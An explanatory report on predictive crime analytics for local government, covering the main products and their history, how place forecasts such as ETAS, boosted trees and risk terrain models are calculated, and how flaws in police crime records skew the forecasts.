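# Predictive crime analytics in local government: evidence, failure modes and accountability

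## What these systems predict and which decisions they inform

Predictive crime analytics, better known as predictive policing, uses statistical and machine-learning software to estimate where crime will happen, or who will be involved in it, in time for police to act. Most buyers are local police departments, which subscribe to a product, connect it to their own records, and change some part of how officers spend their shifts. The case for it rests on a finding few criminologists dispute, that crime concentrates in a small number of places and among a small number of people. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that reviewed the field in 2026, considers the idea sound but the software unproven as a standalone investment, and tells agencies to "adopt with caution".

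### One burglary, from the call to the patrol

Suppose a woman comes home at six in the evening, finds her back door forced and calls the emergency number. The call-taker opens an incident in the computer-aided dispatch system, the software that logs calls and assigns officers to them. An officer attends and writes a report, which goes into the records management system, the department's permanent database. The record includes an offence code, a map coordinate and a time. Because nobody saw the break-in, the time is a range, perhaps from eight in the morning to six in the evening.

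Reported crimes enter police records because a victim or witness reports them. Most drug offences are discovered crimes, which enter the records because an officer comes across them. The difference matters a great deal once software directs officers, since they discover crime only where they go.

A typical system divides the city into a grid of squares, often about 150 by 150 metres, and updates its forecasts overnight with new crime records. A newly recorded burglary raises the expected rate in its own square. In products that use the ETAS model (an earthquake aftershock model adapted to crime), it also briefly raises the rate nearby. The software then ranks the squares by expected rate for the coming shift and flags the top few as prediction boxes.

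The next morning, a sergeant goes through the boxes at the shift briefing, or officers find them on a phone or an in-car screen. Between calls, an officer drives to one and stays for a while. According to SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the US company's patrol product, ResourceRouter, uses a timer to keep officers at a spot for a short period, often 15 minutes, to create a deterrent effect that the company believes can last for hours. The system logs the visit. If the officer makes an arrest there, the arrest is recorded too and, depending on the product, may enter the next night's calculation.

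The forecast marks an area on a map but does not specify what officers should do there. They might sit in a marked car, check back doors, talk to shopkeepers or stop pedestrians, and these actions have very different effects on residents.

### Three products under one name

In 2013 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a guide that sorted predictive methods by whether they predict where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, or who committed a crime already recorded. R Street notes that the last of these is closer to an investigative aid than a forecast. Sorting the products by who acts on the output is more useful to someone considering a purchase.

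A place-based forecast ranks small areas by how much crime the software predicts there in a coming shift, day or week. Patrol sergeants and officers usually use these forecasts. Risk terrain modelling maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties instead of relying on past crimes alone, so it can flag a place before anyone has recorded a crime there. Because it suggests a reason for the risk as well as a location, licensing officers and the people who board up empty buildings can also act on it.

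A person-based risk score is a number estimating how likely a named person is to offend or be a victim. Chicago's police launched the best-known example, the Strategic Subject List, in 2012. It gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for their likelihood of being a "party to violence", which covered both shooters and people who got shot. Officers therefore could not tell from a high score whether someone was more likely to shoot or be shot. Detectives, home-visit teams and sometimes social workers act on such scores, and the outcome for the person depends largely on which of them gets the name. Focused deterrence programmes pair a direct warning with an offer of services, and R Street finds strong evidence for them. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to choose people for repeated visits by deputies, often at night.

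The remaining products divide patrol time or combine records, and they are the hardest to categorize. Some help shift commanders plan and check patrols. In South Bend, Indiana, supervisors use ResourceRouter to follow in real time whether officers have completed their directed patrols, a police commander said in a SoundThinking release (2025). Others join separate databases so that detectives, dispatchers and analysts can search them together. Peregrine, a San Francisco company that sells such a platform, lists uses beyond patrol, such as managing jails for the Orange County Sheriff's Department and alerting a New Mexico State Police unit to incidents involving motor vehicles. The New York Police Department's in-house tool, Patternizr, has a narrower use. It helps analysts find burglaries, robberies and thefts in different precincts that may belong to one series, but it does not make forecasts.

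These categories overlap. ResourceRouter's maker sells it as patrol management, but the software chooses where to patrol, so it includes a place-based forecast. Buyers should ask what the software estimates and who receives the estimate, and give little weight to the product category.

### The practices forecasting was meant to improve

Police were mapping crime long before they bought forecasts. Hot spots policing concentrates patrols on small places where past crime has clustered, with or without forecasting software. An analyst plots about a year of incidents and marks the blocks and corners with the most, and the commander sends officers there repeatedly. R Street counts the evidence for hot spots policing among the strongest in criminology.

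CompStat is a way of managing police commanders that the New York Police Department introduced in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. Staff compiled crime figures for each precinct every week, and senior officers questioned precinct commanders about maps of crime and what they were doing about the clusters they showed. Many other departments copied it.

A CompStat meeting reviews the previous week's crime, and a hot spot map drawn from a year of records barely changes from month to month. Forecasting vendors promised a map for each shift that took account of the previous day's burglaries.

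The central dispute about place-based products is how much that freshness adds. If the worst corners this year are mostly the worst corners of last year, the old map is already a good forecast and software can improve on it only slightly. R Street comes close to this view, arguing that where place-based prediction has worked, it has largely reproduced hot spots policing, which makes it hard to say what the algorithm added to a well-drawn pin map. R Street still sees value in risk terrain modelling, because explaining why a corner is dangerous gives a city something to fix.

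### Rise and retreat

As chief of the Los Angeles police in the late 2000s, Bratton began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models. In 2011 it backed working programmes in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, and paid RAND to evaluate them.

The commercial product PredPol grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. R Street says it became the most widely used predictive policing software in the country. For several years its main competitor was HunchLab, made by the Philadelphia mapping firm Azavea. ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot-detection microphones, bought HunchLab in 2018 and developed it into the product it now calls ResourceRouter.

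Kent Police, an early British user of PredPol, stopped using it in 2018. In 2019 Chicago retired its Strategic Subject List and Los Angeles ended LASER, its person-focused programme. In 2020 Los Angeles dropped PredPol, and Santa Cruz, California, PredPol's home city, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The reasons for these decisions ranged from thin evidence of any benefit to unreliable scores. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over its customers.

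### Who uses what in late 2026

SoundThinking is now the main US seller of place-based forecasts, but forecasts are a small part of what it sells. The company had about 319 customers at the end of 2025, and its annual report says ShotSpotter, its gunshot detection system, was in 178 cities. ShotSpotter brought in $67.6 million of roughly $95 million in annual recurring revenue. In the report's letter to shareholders, the chief executive presents four products as the basis of the company's future, and they do not include ResourceRouter, its forecasting product.

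According to the 2025 release, ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled during 2024, but the release doesn't give the number of customers, so the growth could be from a very low base. The chief of police in East Chicago, Indiana, credits the software with helping to fill the gap after the department lost 45% of its manpower. This isn't evidence that the software chooses patrol locations well, since a short-staffed department could plausibly find it useful just to have patrols planned for it.

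The company's finances also matter to buyers. In August 2026, SoundThinking told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that it had cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $109 million to no more than $100 million. It reported a quarterly net loss of $4.8 million and blamed much of the fall in revenue on contracts that customers had not renewed or had renewed late. ResourceRouter was still in the product list.

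Newer features also draft documents for police and councils. CrimeTracer, SoundThinking's records search tool, automatically generates shift briefings with recent incidents and crime patterns for an officer's area. *SoundThinking Announces SafetySmart Field Agent*, a June 2026 company release reproduced by Field Technologies Online, describes an AI assistant that drafts pre-shift briefings, deployment-planning material and summaries for the city council. The assistant was then in beta testing with more than 20 agencies. The company says that authorised staff review the output before anyone acts on it. Even so, a councillor could read an account of patrols written by the same software that helped plan them, and should ask who checked the figures.

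Larger investments have gone to platforms that combine records. Lazarus (2026) reported in *The AI company powering public safety operations for the 2026 World Cup* that Peregrine had raised $250 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion, nearly three times its value 15 months earlier. The company says it serves more than 400 agencies and organisations, covering about 125 million people in North America, and its co-founder Nick Noone expected to be working with close to 1,000 cities by the end of the year. The platform connects police records, 911 logs, permit databases and sensor feeds that an agency already holds, and logs who looked at what. The company says it does not use facial recognition or collect new data. The press coverage Peregrine lists includes the police in San Francisco, Glendale, Peel in Ontario, and Los Angeles, where the department gave up both of its best-known prediction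 programmes.

Residents have opposed these contracts at council meetings. Some object to Noone's years at Palantir, the data company that works for US military and intelligence agencies. Critics quoted in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, 2026) also fear for privacy and expect more racial profiling. A search tool makes no prediction that a city could later check against recorded crime, so most accuracy tests do not apply. The remaining questions are who may search, for what reason, and what an officer may do with the result. Contracts can fix the answers for years. The City of Santa Ana (2025), in California, approved a Peregrine agreement in December 2025 that runs until December 2028.

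Large suppliers of police equipment are moving the same way. Police Magazine's *How Motorola Solutions’ New “Insights” Platform Helps Public Safety Agencies Identify Trends* (2026) announced another AI analytics product in October. A city may also act on predictions from systems it did not buy. Cushing and Masnick's *predictive policing* describes a 404 Media investigation from September 2026, which found that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then pull drivers over.

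England and Wales are planning a more centralised system. In August 2025 the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a crime map covering both countries, with £4 million for a first phase, prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, from UKRI, the public research funder that runs the project, describes four initial projects, which between them map hot spots, analyse offender networks and study how online behaviour affects violence on the street. The map is to draw on data shared between police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Several of these inputs concern individuals, although ministers present the result as a map of places. Councils would also supply data to the map and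 have their own duties to the people in that data.

UKRI announced the second phase on 14 April 2026 as one of five projects sharing £50 million. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) lists the map's targets as knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behaviour, all at street level. UKRI did not say in that announcement whether the prototypes due the same month had arrived. It set local pilots a target of cutting the targeted crime by 30%, starting with knife crime. The pilots will combine the map's data with problem-oriented policing (analysing the cause of a recurring problem and tailoring a response to it), community work and new technology. Nobody will be able to tell how much the map contributed to any fall in knife crime unless some areas get all the other measures without the map.

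The Home Office also plans PoliceAI, a national centre announced in January 2026 to help forces adopt AI tools. It is separate from the crime map, though a force could deal with both.

### What to settle before testing anything

Before a city spends money measuring a forecast's accuracy, the police department should name the decision the forecast will change and the person who makes it. "Sergeants on the late shift will choose where officers go between calls" is specific enough to test, while "officers will be better informed" is too vague. Even an excellent forecast will change nothing if sergeants would have sent cars to the same corners anyway, or if officers have no time between calls.

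A department needs a simple baseline for the new system to beat, such as a count of last year's crimes or the map its own analyst already draws. Vendors tend to compare crime before and after the purchase, but crime rises and falls for many reasons. The police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that their software gave them little information they did not already have. A department can check for this before signing by asking its analyst to mark the worst places and comparing them with the vendor's map. A person-based score should be compared with the list that detectives or outreach workers would have drawn up themselves, and a records platform with the searches staff can already run.

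The subscription often costs less than the staff time needed to act on the predictions. If a department flags 20 boxes a shift and wants two 15-minute visits to each, the visits take ten officer-hours a shift. Over three shifts a day, that is close to 11,000 hours a year, or about six full-time officers, excluding driving time. Staff also have to clean the data, train colleagues and answer records requests, and residents of the flagged blocks are subject to any extra stops that result from the visits. The department should record what work those six officers would otherwise be doing.

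## How a place forecast is calculated

Place-based forecasts rank each square by a number, and the methods for calculating it range from a tally an analyst can do in a spreadsheet to a model with tens of thousands of rules.

A hypothetical example makes the methods easier to compare. A sergeant has one spare car to send to one of two squares, Box A or Box B. Box A had few burglaries over the past year, but one was yesterday and another was ten days ago. Box B had about twice as many over the year but none in recent weeks.

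### Counts and density maps

The simplest forecast needs only the place and date of each recorded crime. An analyst counts the crimes in each square over some period and ranks the squares by count. The ranking can change with the length of the period. A seven-day count puts Box A first, but a 365-day count puts Box B first.

One compromise is to give recent crimes more weight than older ones. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues) describes a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia that counted crimes from the latest year in full, the year before at half and the year before that at a quarter. A corner with 8, 2 and 2 crimes (latest year first) would score 9.5, while a corner with 2, 6 and 12 would score 8 despite having had more crimes in total.

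When crimes are simply counted by grid square, a burglary just outside a square adds nothing to its count. Kernel density estimation fixes this by spreading each crime into a small hill centred on its location and adding up the hills. The analyst chooses a bandwidth, which sets how wide the hills are. With a common bell-shaped hill and a bandwidth of 200 metres, a crime 100 metres away counts 0.88 times as much as one on the spot, and one 400 metres away counts 0.14 times as much. A narrow bandwidth gives a map of scattered dots, while a wide one blurs a high-crime corner into the surrounding neighbourhood. Amsterdam's police analysts drew maps like this before they had forecasting software, according to *CAS*, a 2014 presentation by Willems, one of the force's data miners.

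A basic density map gives a burglary from last spring the same weight as one from yesterday. Later versions give older crimes less weight, and *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) treats these versions as a foundation for the forecasting models that followed.

### The ETAS model

The ETAS model combines the long-term patterns captured by an annual count with the recent changes captured by a weekly one, and estimates from the data how much weight to give each. Mohler and colleagues adapted it from earthquakes to crime and ran it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of them co-founded PredPol, which built its product on the model. The inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

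For each box, the model gives an expected rate of crime at a given moment:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θ · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t.
- μₙ is the background rate, the steady level of crime that the box would have without any aftershocks. Each box has its own.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the box, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since then. The Σ adds up the effect of every earlier crime.
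- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- ω controls how fast the effect fades. The average delay before an aftershock is 1/ω days.

A new crime immediately adds θ times ω to the daily rate. This addition shrinks every day and adds up to θ over all future days. If θ is below 1, each chain of aftershocks eventually dies out.

Now take Box A with a μ of 0.02 crimes a day, θ of 0.3 and ω of 0.1. Yesterday's burglary adds 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.027. The one from ten days ago adds 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−1), or about 0.011. With the background, the rate is about 0.058 a day. Box B has a μ of 0.04 and no recent burglaries, so its rate is 0.04 and it ranks below Box A. If nobody commits another burglary in either box, the order changes within a week:

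| Days from now | Age of Box A's burglaries (days) | Box A | Box B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 10 | 0.058 | 0.040 | A |
| 3 | 4 and 13 | 0.048 | 0.040 | A |
| 6 | 7 and 16 | 0.041 | 0.040 | A |
| 7 | 8 and 17 | 0.039 | 0.040 | B |
| 14 | 15 and 24 | 0.029 | 0.040 | B |
| 30 | 31 and 40 | 0.022 | 0.040 | B |

A new burglary in Box B would immediately raise its rate from 0.04 to 0.07 and put it ahead of Box A on any of these days.

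Even at 0.058, there is about a 94% chance that Box A has no burglary that day. Crime is more likely in a flagged box than elsewhere, but usually nothing happens there during the shift. The numbers in the example are also high compared with Willems's data, in which the average Amsterdam square had a 1.4% chance of a burglary over two weeks, or about 0.001 a day.

If θ is zero, the aftershock term disappears and μ becomes the box's crimes over the past year divided by 365. The annual hot spot map is therefore a special case of ETAS, as Mohler and colleagues point out. How much the aftershock term adds depends on the fitted value of θ for a particular city, which a buyer can request from the vendor.

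In the version tested, a crime raises the rate only in its own box. Other models in the same family, known as Hawkes processes, let crime in one area raise the rate in others. *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* (2026) fitted such models to 7.8 million crimes recorded in Chicago since 2001, using the city's 22 police districts as the areas. Burglary and robbery mostly raised later rates in the same district. With all crimes pooled, two districts appeared to influence many of the others. Districts are far too large to serve as patrol boxes, and an apparent influence between two of them may come from something that affects both, so the work is better read as a demonstration of computing speed than as a patrol tool.

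### Fitting the model and running it each morning

Police records don't show which burglaries were aftershocks, so the software has to estimate this along with the model's parameters. It uses expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the expectation step, the software divides each crime among its possible sources, in proportion to what each source added to the rate. Suppose a third burglary happens in Box A today, when the rate is 0.058. The background supplied 0.020 of that, so the burglary counts as 34% background, 47% an aftershock of yesterday's burglary and 19% an aftershock of the one ten days ago.

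The maximisation step turns these shares into new parameters:

- θ becomes the sum of all the aftershock shares divided by the number of crimes.
- ω becomes one divided by the average delay between a crime and its aftershocks, with each pair of crimes weighted by its share.
- μ for each box becomes the sum of that box's background shares divided by the number of days. If the shares add up to 7.3 over 365 days, μ is 0.02.

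Each box gets its own μ, but θ and ω are the same for every box in the area. The model therefore assumes that a burglary triggers further burglaries at the same rate on a street of detached houses as in a block of flats. It also does not account for police patrols that interrupt the chain.

In the trials, a program on the police records server sent the date, time, type and address of each new crime report to the company's cloud servers every hour. At 4 a.m. the system re-estimated the parameters from the previous 365 days, ranked the boxes by expected rate, and put the top 20 for each shift and police division on a map. Commanders printed the map with a list of the nearest cross streets and handed it out at roll call.

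Some of the settings were judgement calls. Mohler and colleagues chose the 365 days subjectively, in line with other hot spots studies. They made the boxes 150 metres square because that was about one city block in Foothill, a Los Angeles police division, and used the same size everywhere, including in Kent. An area with longer blocks or scattered villages might do better with another size.

The daily update changed the ETAS map little. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of one day's ETAS boxes appeared again the next day, 75% appeared 15 days later and 62% after 30 days. With 20 boxes, fewer than one changed per day on average. By contrast, only 27% of the boxes drawn by the division's human analyst appeared again the next day. Either background rates determined most of the ETAS ranking or the aftershocks faded slowly. In both cases, most of the ETAS map showed places where the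 forecast crime rate stayed high for weeks.

### HunchLab's boosted trees

ETAS uses only past crimes. HunchLab, which Azavea sold until 2018, also used information about the place and the calendar. Azavea's *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response* describes the method.

The system first arranges past data into a table. Each row covers one square of the map during one block of time, and records everything that was known beforehand and whether a crime followed. Upturn, a US nonprofit that studies technology and justice, gives the example of Lincoln, Nebraska. Dividing the city into 500-foot (about 150-metre) squares produces about 12,000 cells, and three years contain about 26,000 hours, which makes 312 million rows. Nearly all the rows record no crime, and the software trains on a sample of them.

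*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists the columns used in the city's version of HunchLab. They include crime counts over six periods from 28 to 364 days, and counts over the last 3, 7 and 14 days to catch near repeats (crimes that follow soon after another one close by). The land use columns cover zoning, distance to schools, hospitals and roads, and the density of bus stops. The census columns cover median income, rent, vacant housing and population density, and the calendar columns are the day, week, month and police shift. HunchLab could also use weather and sporting events, but the Philadelphia version left them out.

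The software then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts the rows. The first question might be whether the square had any crime in the past year and, if it did, the next might be whether one happened in the past week. One tree makes many mistakes, so the software uses a method called gradient boosting, in which a second tree corrects the errors of the first, a third corrects the errors that remain, and so on for several hundred trees. The trees can capture combinations that a count can't, such as assaults near bars on Friday nights.

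After enough rounds, the trees start to fit chance patterns in the old data. To decide how many trees to keep, the software holds back part of the table, checks after each round how well the model predicts that part, and picks the number that did best. In Azavea's example, it keeps 53 of 100 trees. A last step converts the model's probabilities into expected counts and corrects consistent errors, such as forecasting too many crimes on Tuesdays.

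HunchLab does this separately for each type of crime, then combines the results into one ranking. For each type, the police department supplies a weight for how serious it is and an estimate of how far patrols can prevent it. Suppose one square has 0.02 expected robberies and 0.03 expected burglaries, and another has 0.005 and 0.06. If every crime counts equally, the second square ranks higher, with 0.065 against 0.05. If the department decides that preventing one robbery counts as much as preventing four burglaries, the first ranks higher, with 0.11 against 0.08. Azavea called the choice of weights "a rather moral question". Councillors can ask for the weights and debate them without understanding boosting.

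The map officers see may also differ from the ranking. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues had the software pick three squares in every police district each day, including districts with little crime. They also allowed a small random element, because officers in another city had grown bored of visiting the same squares repeatedly. Both changes made the forecasts less accurate.

Forecasts from boosted trees are harder to explain afterwards than those from ETAS, because anyone with the three ETAS parameters and a list of crime dates can recalculate a box's score. By the time Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote up the experiment, the log files showing which variables had mattered for each crime type were no longer available, because HunchLab had changed owners. A city that wants to explain its patrols later should have such logs delivered to its own servers.

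SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2023), which covers HunchLab's successor, describes the inputs other than past crime only as "a host of additional variables". It gives more detail about the crimes the model leaves out, which include domestic violence, shoplifting and most of the minor offences that officers tend to discover themselves.

### Risk terrain modelling

Some of HunchLab's columns come from risk terrain modelling, a much simpler method that researchers at Rutgers University developed and that can also be used on its own. The inputs are a map of past crimes of one type and maps of features that might attract crime, such as bars, bus stops and vacant buildings. For each square, the software measures the distance to the nearest bar or counts the bars nearby, and does the same for every other feature.

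The next step is to select the features that matter. According to Urban Spatial, a site that publishes free code for such models, the Rutgers software RTMDx starts with a penalised regression, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. Stepwise selection then adds or removes features one at a time, depending on whether each improves the fit. The remaining features go into a Poisson regression, the standard regression for counts, which gives each feature a multiplier.

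If the multipliers are 2.5 for a bar within a block, 1.5 for a bus stop and 2 for a cluster of vacant buildings, a corner with all three has an estimated risk 2.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 7.5 times that of a corner with none. A corner with only a bus stop has 1.5 times the risk. The first corner ranks higher even if it had no recorded crime last year, whereas a count or ETAS would not rank it higher in that case. The scores change only when someone updates the feature maps or refits the model, so they suit a quarterly plan better than a nightly patrol list.

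The software learns the multipliers from past crime records, so if residents near bars report more of the crimes they suffer, bars will look more dangerous than they are. A multiplier also shows only that a feature is associated with crime, not that it causes it. Bus stops, for example, are often on busy streets, and moving a stop may leave the robberies where they were. A city that plans to spend money on changing these features should first look at what happens at the flagged corners.

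Risk terrain modelling is also cheap. When Urban Spatial compared prices, a police agency paid $4,995 a year for RTMDx, while HunchLab could cost $15,000 a year for every 50,000 residents. A city analyst who can code can build a similar model for free by following Urban Spatial's *Geospatial risk modeling*, a textbook chapter on the same kind of regression.

### Neural networks and language models

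Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of adjustable weights, which training tunes until the outputs match past results. Police used them for forecasting long before commercial products appeared. In the 1990s, Olligschlaeger built an early warning system for the Pittsburgh police that predicted where 911 calls about drugs would surge. Two decades later, in the same city, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, used a 12-month moving average to find chronic hot spots and a single-layer neural network to find temporary ones. Pittsburgh dropped the programme in 2020, when its mayor raised concerns about racial bias, Route Fifty reported.

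Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) uses a neural network to forecast where crime will occur. Willems's team divided the map into 125-metre squares and excluded open water and pasture, leaving 11,500. For each square, at two-week intervals over three years, they recorded what the police could have known on that date: past crimes in that square and adjacent ones, local businesses, census figures, and the distance to the homes of known offenders. They then trained the network to predict crime in the following two weeks from these records.

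Willems also reduced the burglary model to a few simple rules. A square's chance of a burglary in the next two weeks rises from 1.4% to 4.7% if it had one in the past three months. It rises to 6.1% if the ten nearest known burglars also live within 400 metres on average, and to 7.2% if there was also a burglary in the past four weeks. Much of the increase therefore comes from the first rule. The second rule means that where individuals lived affected the scores, even though CAS was a place-based forecast.

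The Dutch police later took CAS nationwide and simplified it. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* describes the final version as a logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network. It used 12 weeks of incidents in and around each square and the number of known suspects living nearby. The police began phasing it out on 1 December 2025. The justice minister said in written answers to the Dutch parliament that its exact operational value had been unclear (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026).

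Recent research models are much larger. *Crime Forecasting* (2025) uses one common design, which treats each day's crime map as a frame in a film and predicts the next frame. Convolutional layers combine each square with its neighbours, and a recurrent layer carries information forward from earlier frames. These models are attractive because nobody has to specify in advance how crime spreads, whereas ETAS assumes a particular curve.

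Other researchers want one model that works in many cities, which would help a town with too few crimes to train its own. The model in *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025) treats a city as a network of linked squares, each three kilometres wide. A square that size covers the area of 400 prediction boxes, so a sergeant could learn little from the forecast that an experienced officer doesn't already know. *UrbanVerse* (2026) covers crime, service calls and other counts across cities. One of the models tested there missed a region's crime total by about 78 crimes on average, which suggests that the regional totals are large. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) used small squares and added data on people's movements, but many of the squares its model flagged had no crime. Small squares make forecasting harder for any method because most of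 them have no crime on most days.

Language models can make a forecast without any local crime records. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) gave models including GPT-5.4 descriptions of neighbourhoods' shops and other points of interest, and asked them to estimate income, population density and crime. Adding data on where people travel improved the income estimates most consistently. Results for crime were mixed, and the researchers suggest this may be partly because cities report crime differently. GPT-5.4 identified the broad rich and poor areas but gave neighbouring areas similar income estimates. If it does the same with crime, it can't help an officer choose between two adjacent corners. *CrimeMind* (2025) uses language-model agents to simulate crime in a city and compares the simulated hot spots with real ones.

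Forecasting without crime records is impressive, but police departments have years of records, which the oldest methods already use well. Language models might add more by reading the free text of officers' reports, which none of the four main methods uses.

No city is publicly known to direct patrols with any of these 2025 and 2026 models. Police are starting to use language models mainly for paperwork, such as the briefings that SoundThinking's new assistant drafts. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that language models could do for police in England and Wales, along with 17 risks, and focuses on how errors could affect a criminal case as it progresses. A vendor who offers a council an "AI" forecast today is probably selling something closer to HunchLab than to GPT-5.4, and should be able to say which of the methods above the forecast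 uses.

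## Checking the crime records that go in

Police departments that use place-based forecasts train them mainly on their own crime records. A record exists only if someone notices the offence and tells the police, an officer accepts it as a crime, and someone classifies it and enters a place and time. An error at any of these steps can affect the forecast.

### From an offence to a record

Many victims don't report crimes to the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites US survey figures for 2018, in which 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults were reported to the police. Some victims don't report because they fear reprisals, know the offender or expect the police to treat the matter as trivial. Older victims report more often,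 as do people whose attacker had a weapon.

Crime reporting rates are hard to predict from a neighbourhood's demographics. In one US study that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. The rates also change over time. Milwaukee residents became far less likely to report crime, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

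The police then decide whether to record what they hear. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where officers tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in its racially mixed areas were less willing to complain at all, and the finished database shows none of these patterns.

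Commanders can also have reasons to keep recorded crime down. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey of more than a hundred retired New York captains and higher-ranking officers, who said that pressure for annual crime reductions had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Some precinct commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. A later review that the department commissioned confirmed the manipulation.

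A crime that police recorded can still be missing from a forecast if they classified it wrongly. Between 2005 and 2012 the Los Angeles police logged about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences. The error came to light only in 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence to confirm whether the software used those records. According to Government Technology, PredPol forecast aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, car break-ins, car theft and homicide. A serious assault filed as a minor offence would not be counted among these.

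The time can be wrong too. For the burglary at the back door, the officer could give only a ten-hour range. If the database keeps only the time of the call, it will show most daytime burglaries as evening ones, and patrols planned from separate forecasts for each shift will arrive too late. An analyst can avoid this by counting a tenth of the burglary in each of the ten hours.

Police in Hagerstown, Maryland, began using PredPol in 2014, according to *Hagerstown Police Department*, an entry in Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology. The service cost $15,000 a year, and the department cancelled it in 2018 after commissioning a study. The study found that location errors, caused by crimes reported at a police station, had skewed the data and the predictions, and that the software was ineffective. The case appears in *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from NACDL, the US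 association of criminal defence lawyers.

The probable cause is that when someone reports a stolen bicycle at the police station, the clerk enters the station's own address, so the software counts a theft there. Thirty such entries a year would give the station's square a rate of about 0.08 crimes a day, higher than Box A (0.058) or Box B (0.04) in the earlier example, and the software would recommend patrolling it. Correcting the entry form would not remove the old errors. In Fox 5 DC's *New law enforcement tool lets officers predict where crime will happen*, Hagerstown's acting chief said that the program used three to ten years of data.

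### Reported and discovered crime

Victims and witnesses supply about 80% of the crime reports that police receive, and officers on the scene about 6%, according to the 2024 study of under-reporting. The rest come from alarm systems, other officials and offenders. These proportions differ greatly between crime types, so how to interpret a rising count depends on the type of crime.

Victims of burglary and car theft find out about the crime and often need a police report for their insurer, so whether they report it depends very little on how heavily police patrol the area. Drug offences often have no direct victim to inform the police, as CREST's *Bad Data, Worse Predictions* points out, so most records of them begin with an officer. The same is true of much public drinking and loitering, and of weapons that officers find in searches.

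Suppose dealers make the same number of sales in two parks, and officers make one drug arrest for every 20 hours they spend in either. If they spend 200 hours in the first park and 40 in the second, the database will contain ten offences for the first and two for the second. Swapping the patrols would reverse these counts, even if the dealing stayed the same. A forecast trained on these records mostly reflects where officers have been, and the error grows when officers patrol where it directs them and it is retrained on the resulting arrests. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses this process mathematically.

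Vendors know that enforcement bias can affect crime records. PredPol left out drug offences and traffic citations. For minor disorder, HunchLab's makers said they preferred calls from the public, which they considered free of enforcement bias. Richardson and colleagues object that callers have biases too. They also cite a 2018 US National Academies report that leaves open whether calls for service are racially biased.

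The objection to using crimes that police discover themselves is well established, but data on reported crimes may also be inaccurate. Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose 2016 article on predictive policing is excerpted in the AI Incident Database, wrote that "police records do not measure crime". They argued that the records reflect a mixture of offending, police strategy and relations between police and residents. Because residents report many of the crimes in police databases, Lum and Isaac thought that much of the bias might come from the community instead of the police, and that the balance probably varied by crime type.

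Some cities' crime records do not show whether a patrol officer or a member of the public reported an incident. This was true of the reports that police in Plainfield, New Jersey, provided for The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). One catch-all class in those reports combined kidnapping, illegal dumping, drinking in public and alerts from gunshot sensors. Patrol reports depend on where officers are sent, and sensor alerts similarly come only from neighbourhoods where the city has installed microphones.

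### Equal crime, unequal reporting

Even a forecast trained only on victims' reports will be wrong if some areas report more than others. For example, two districts, North and South, might each have 200 burglaries a year. Residents report 60% of them in North and 30% in South, so the police record 120 in North and 60 in South, and burglary appears twice as common in North.

Ranking makes the gap worse. Suppose each district has ten squares with 20 burglaries in each. On average, the records will show 12 per square in North and 6 in South. A department that flags the top ten squares will send nearly all its extra patrols to North, although a fair split would be five squares in each district. A South square would need 40 burglaries to match a North square with 20. If both districts reported 30%, the totals would be too low but the ranking would be about right, so a city has to look for differences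 in reporting between areas.

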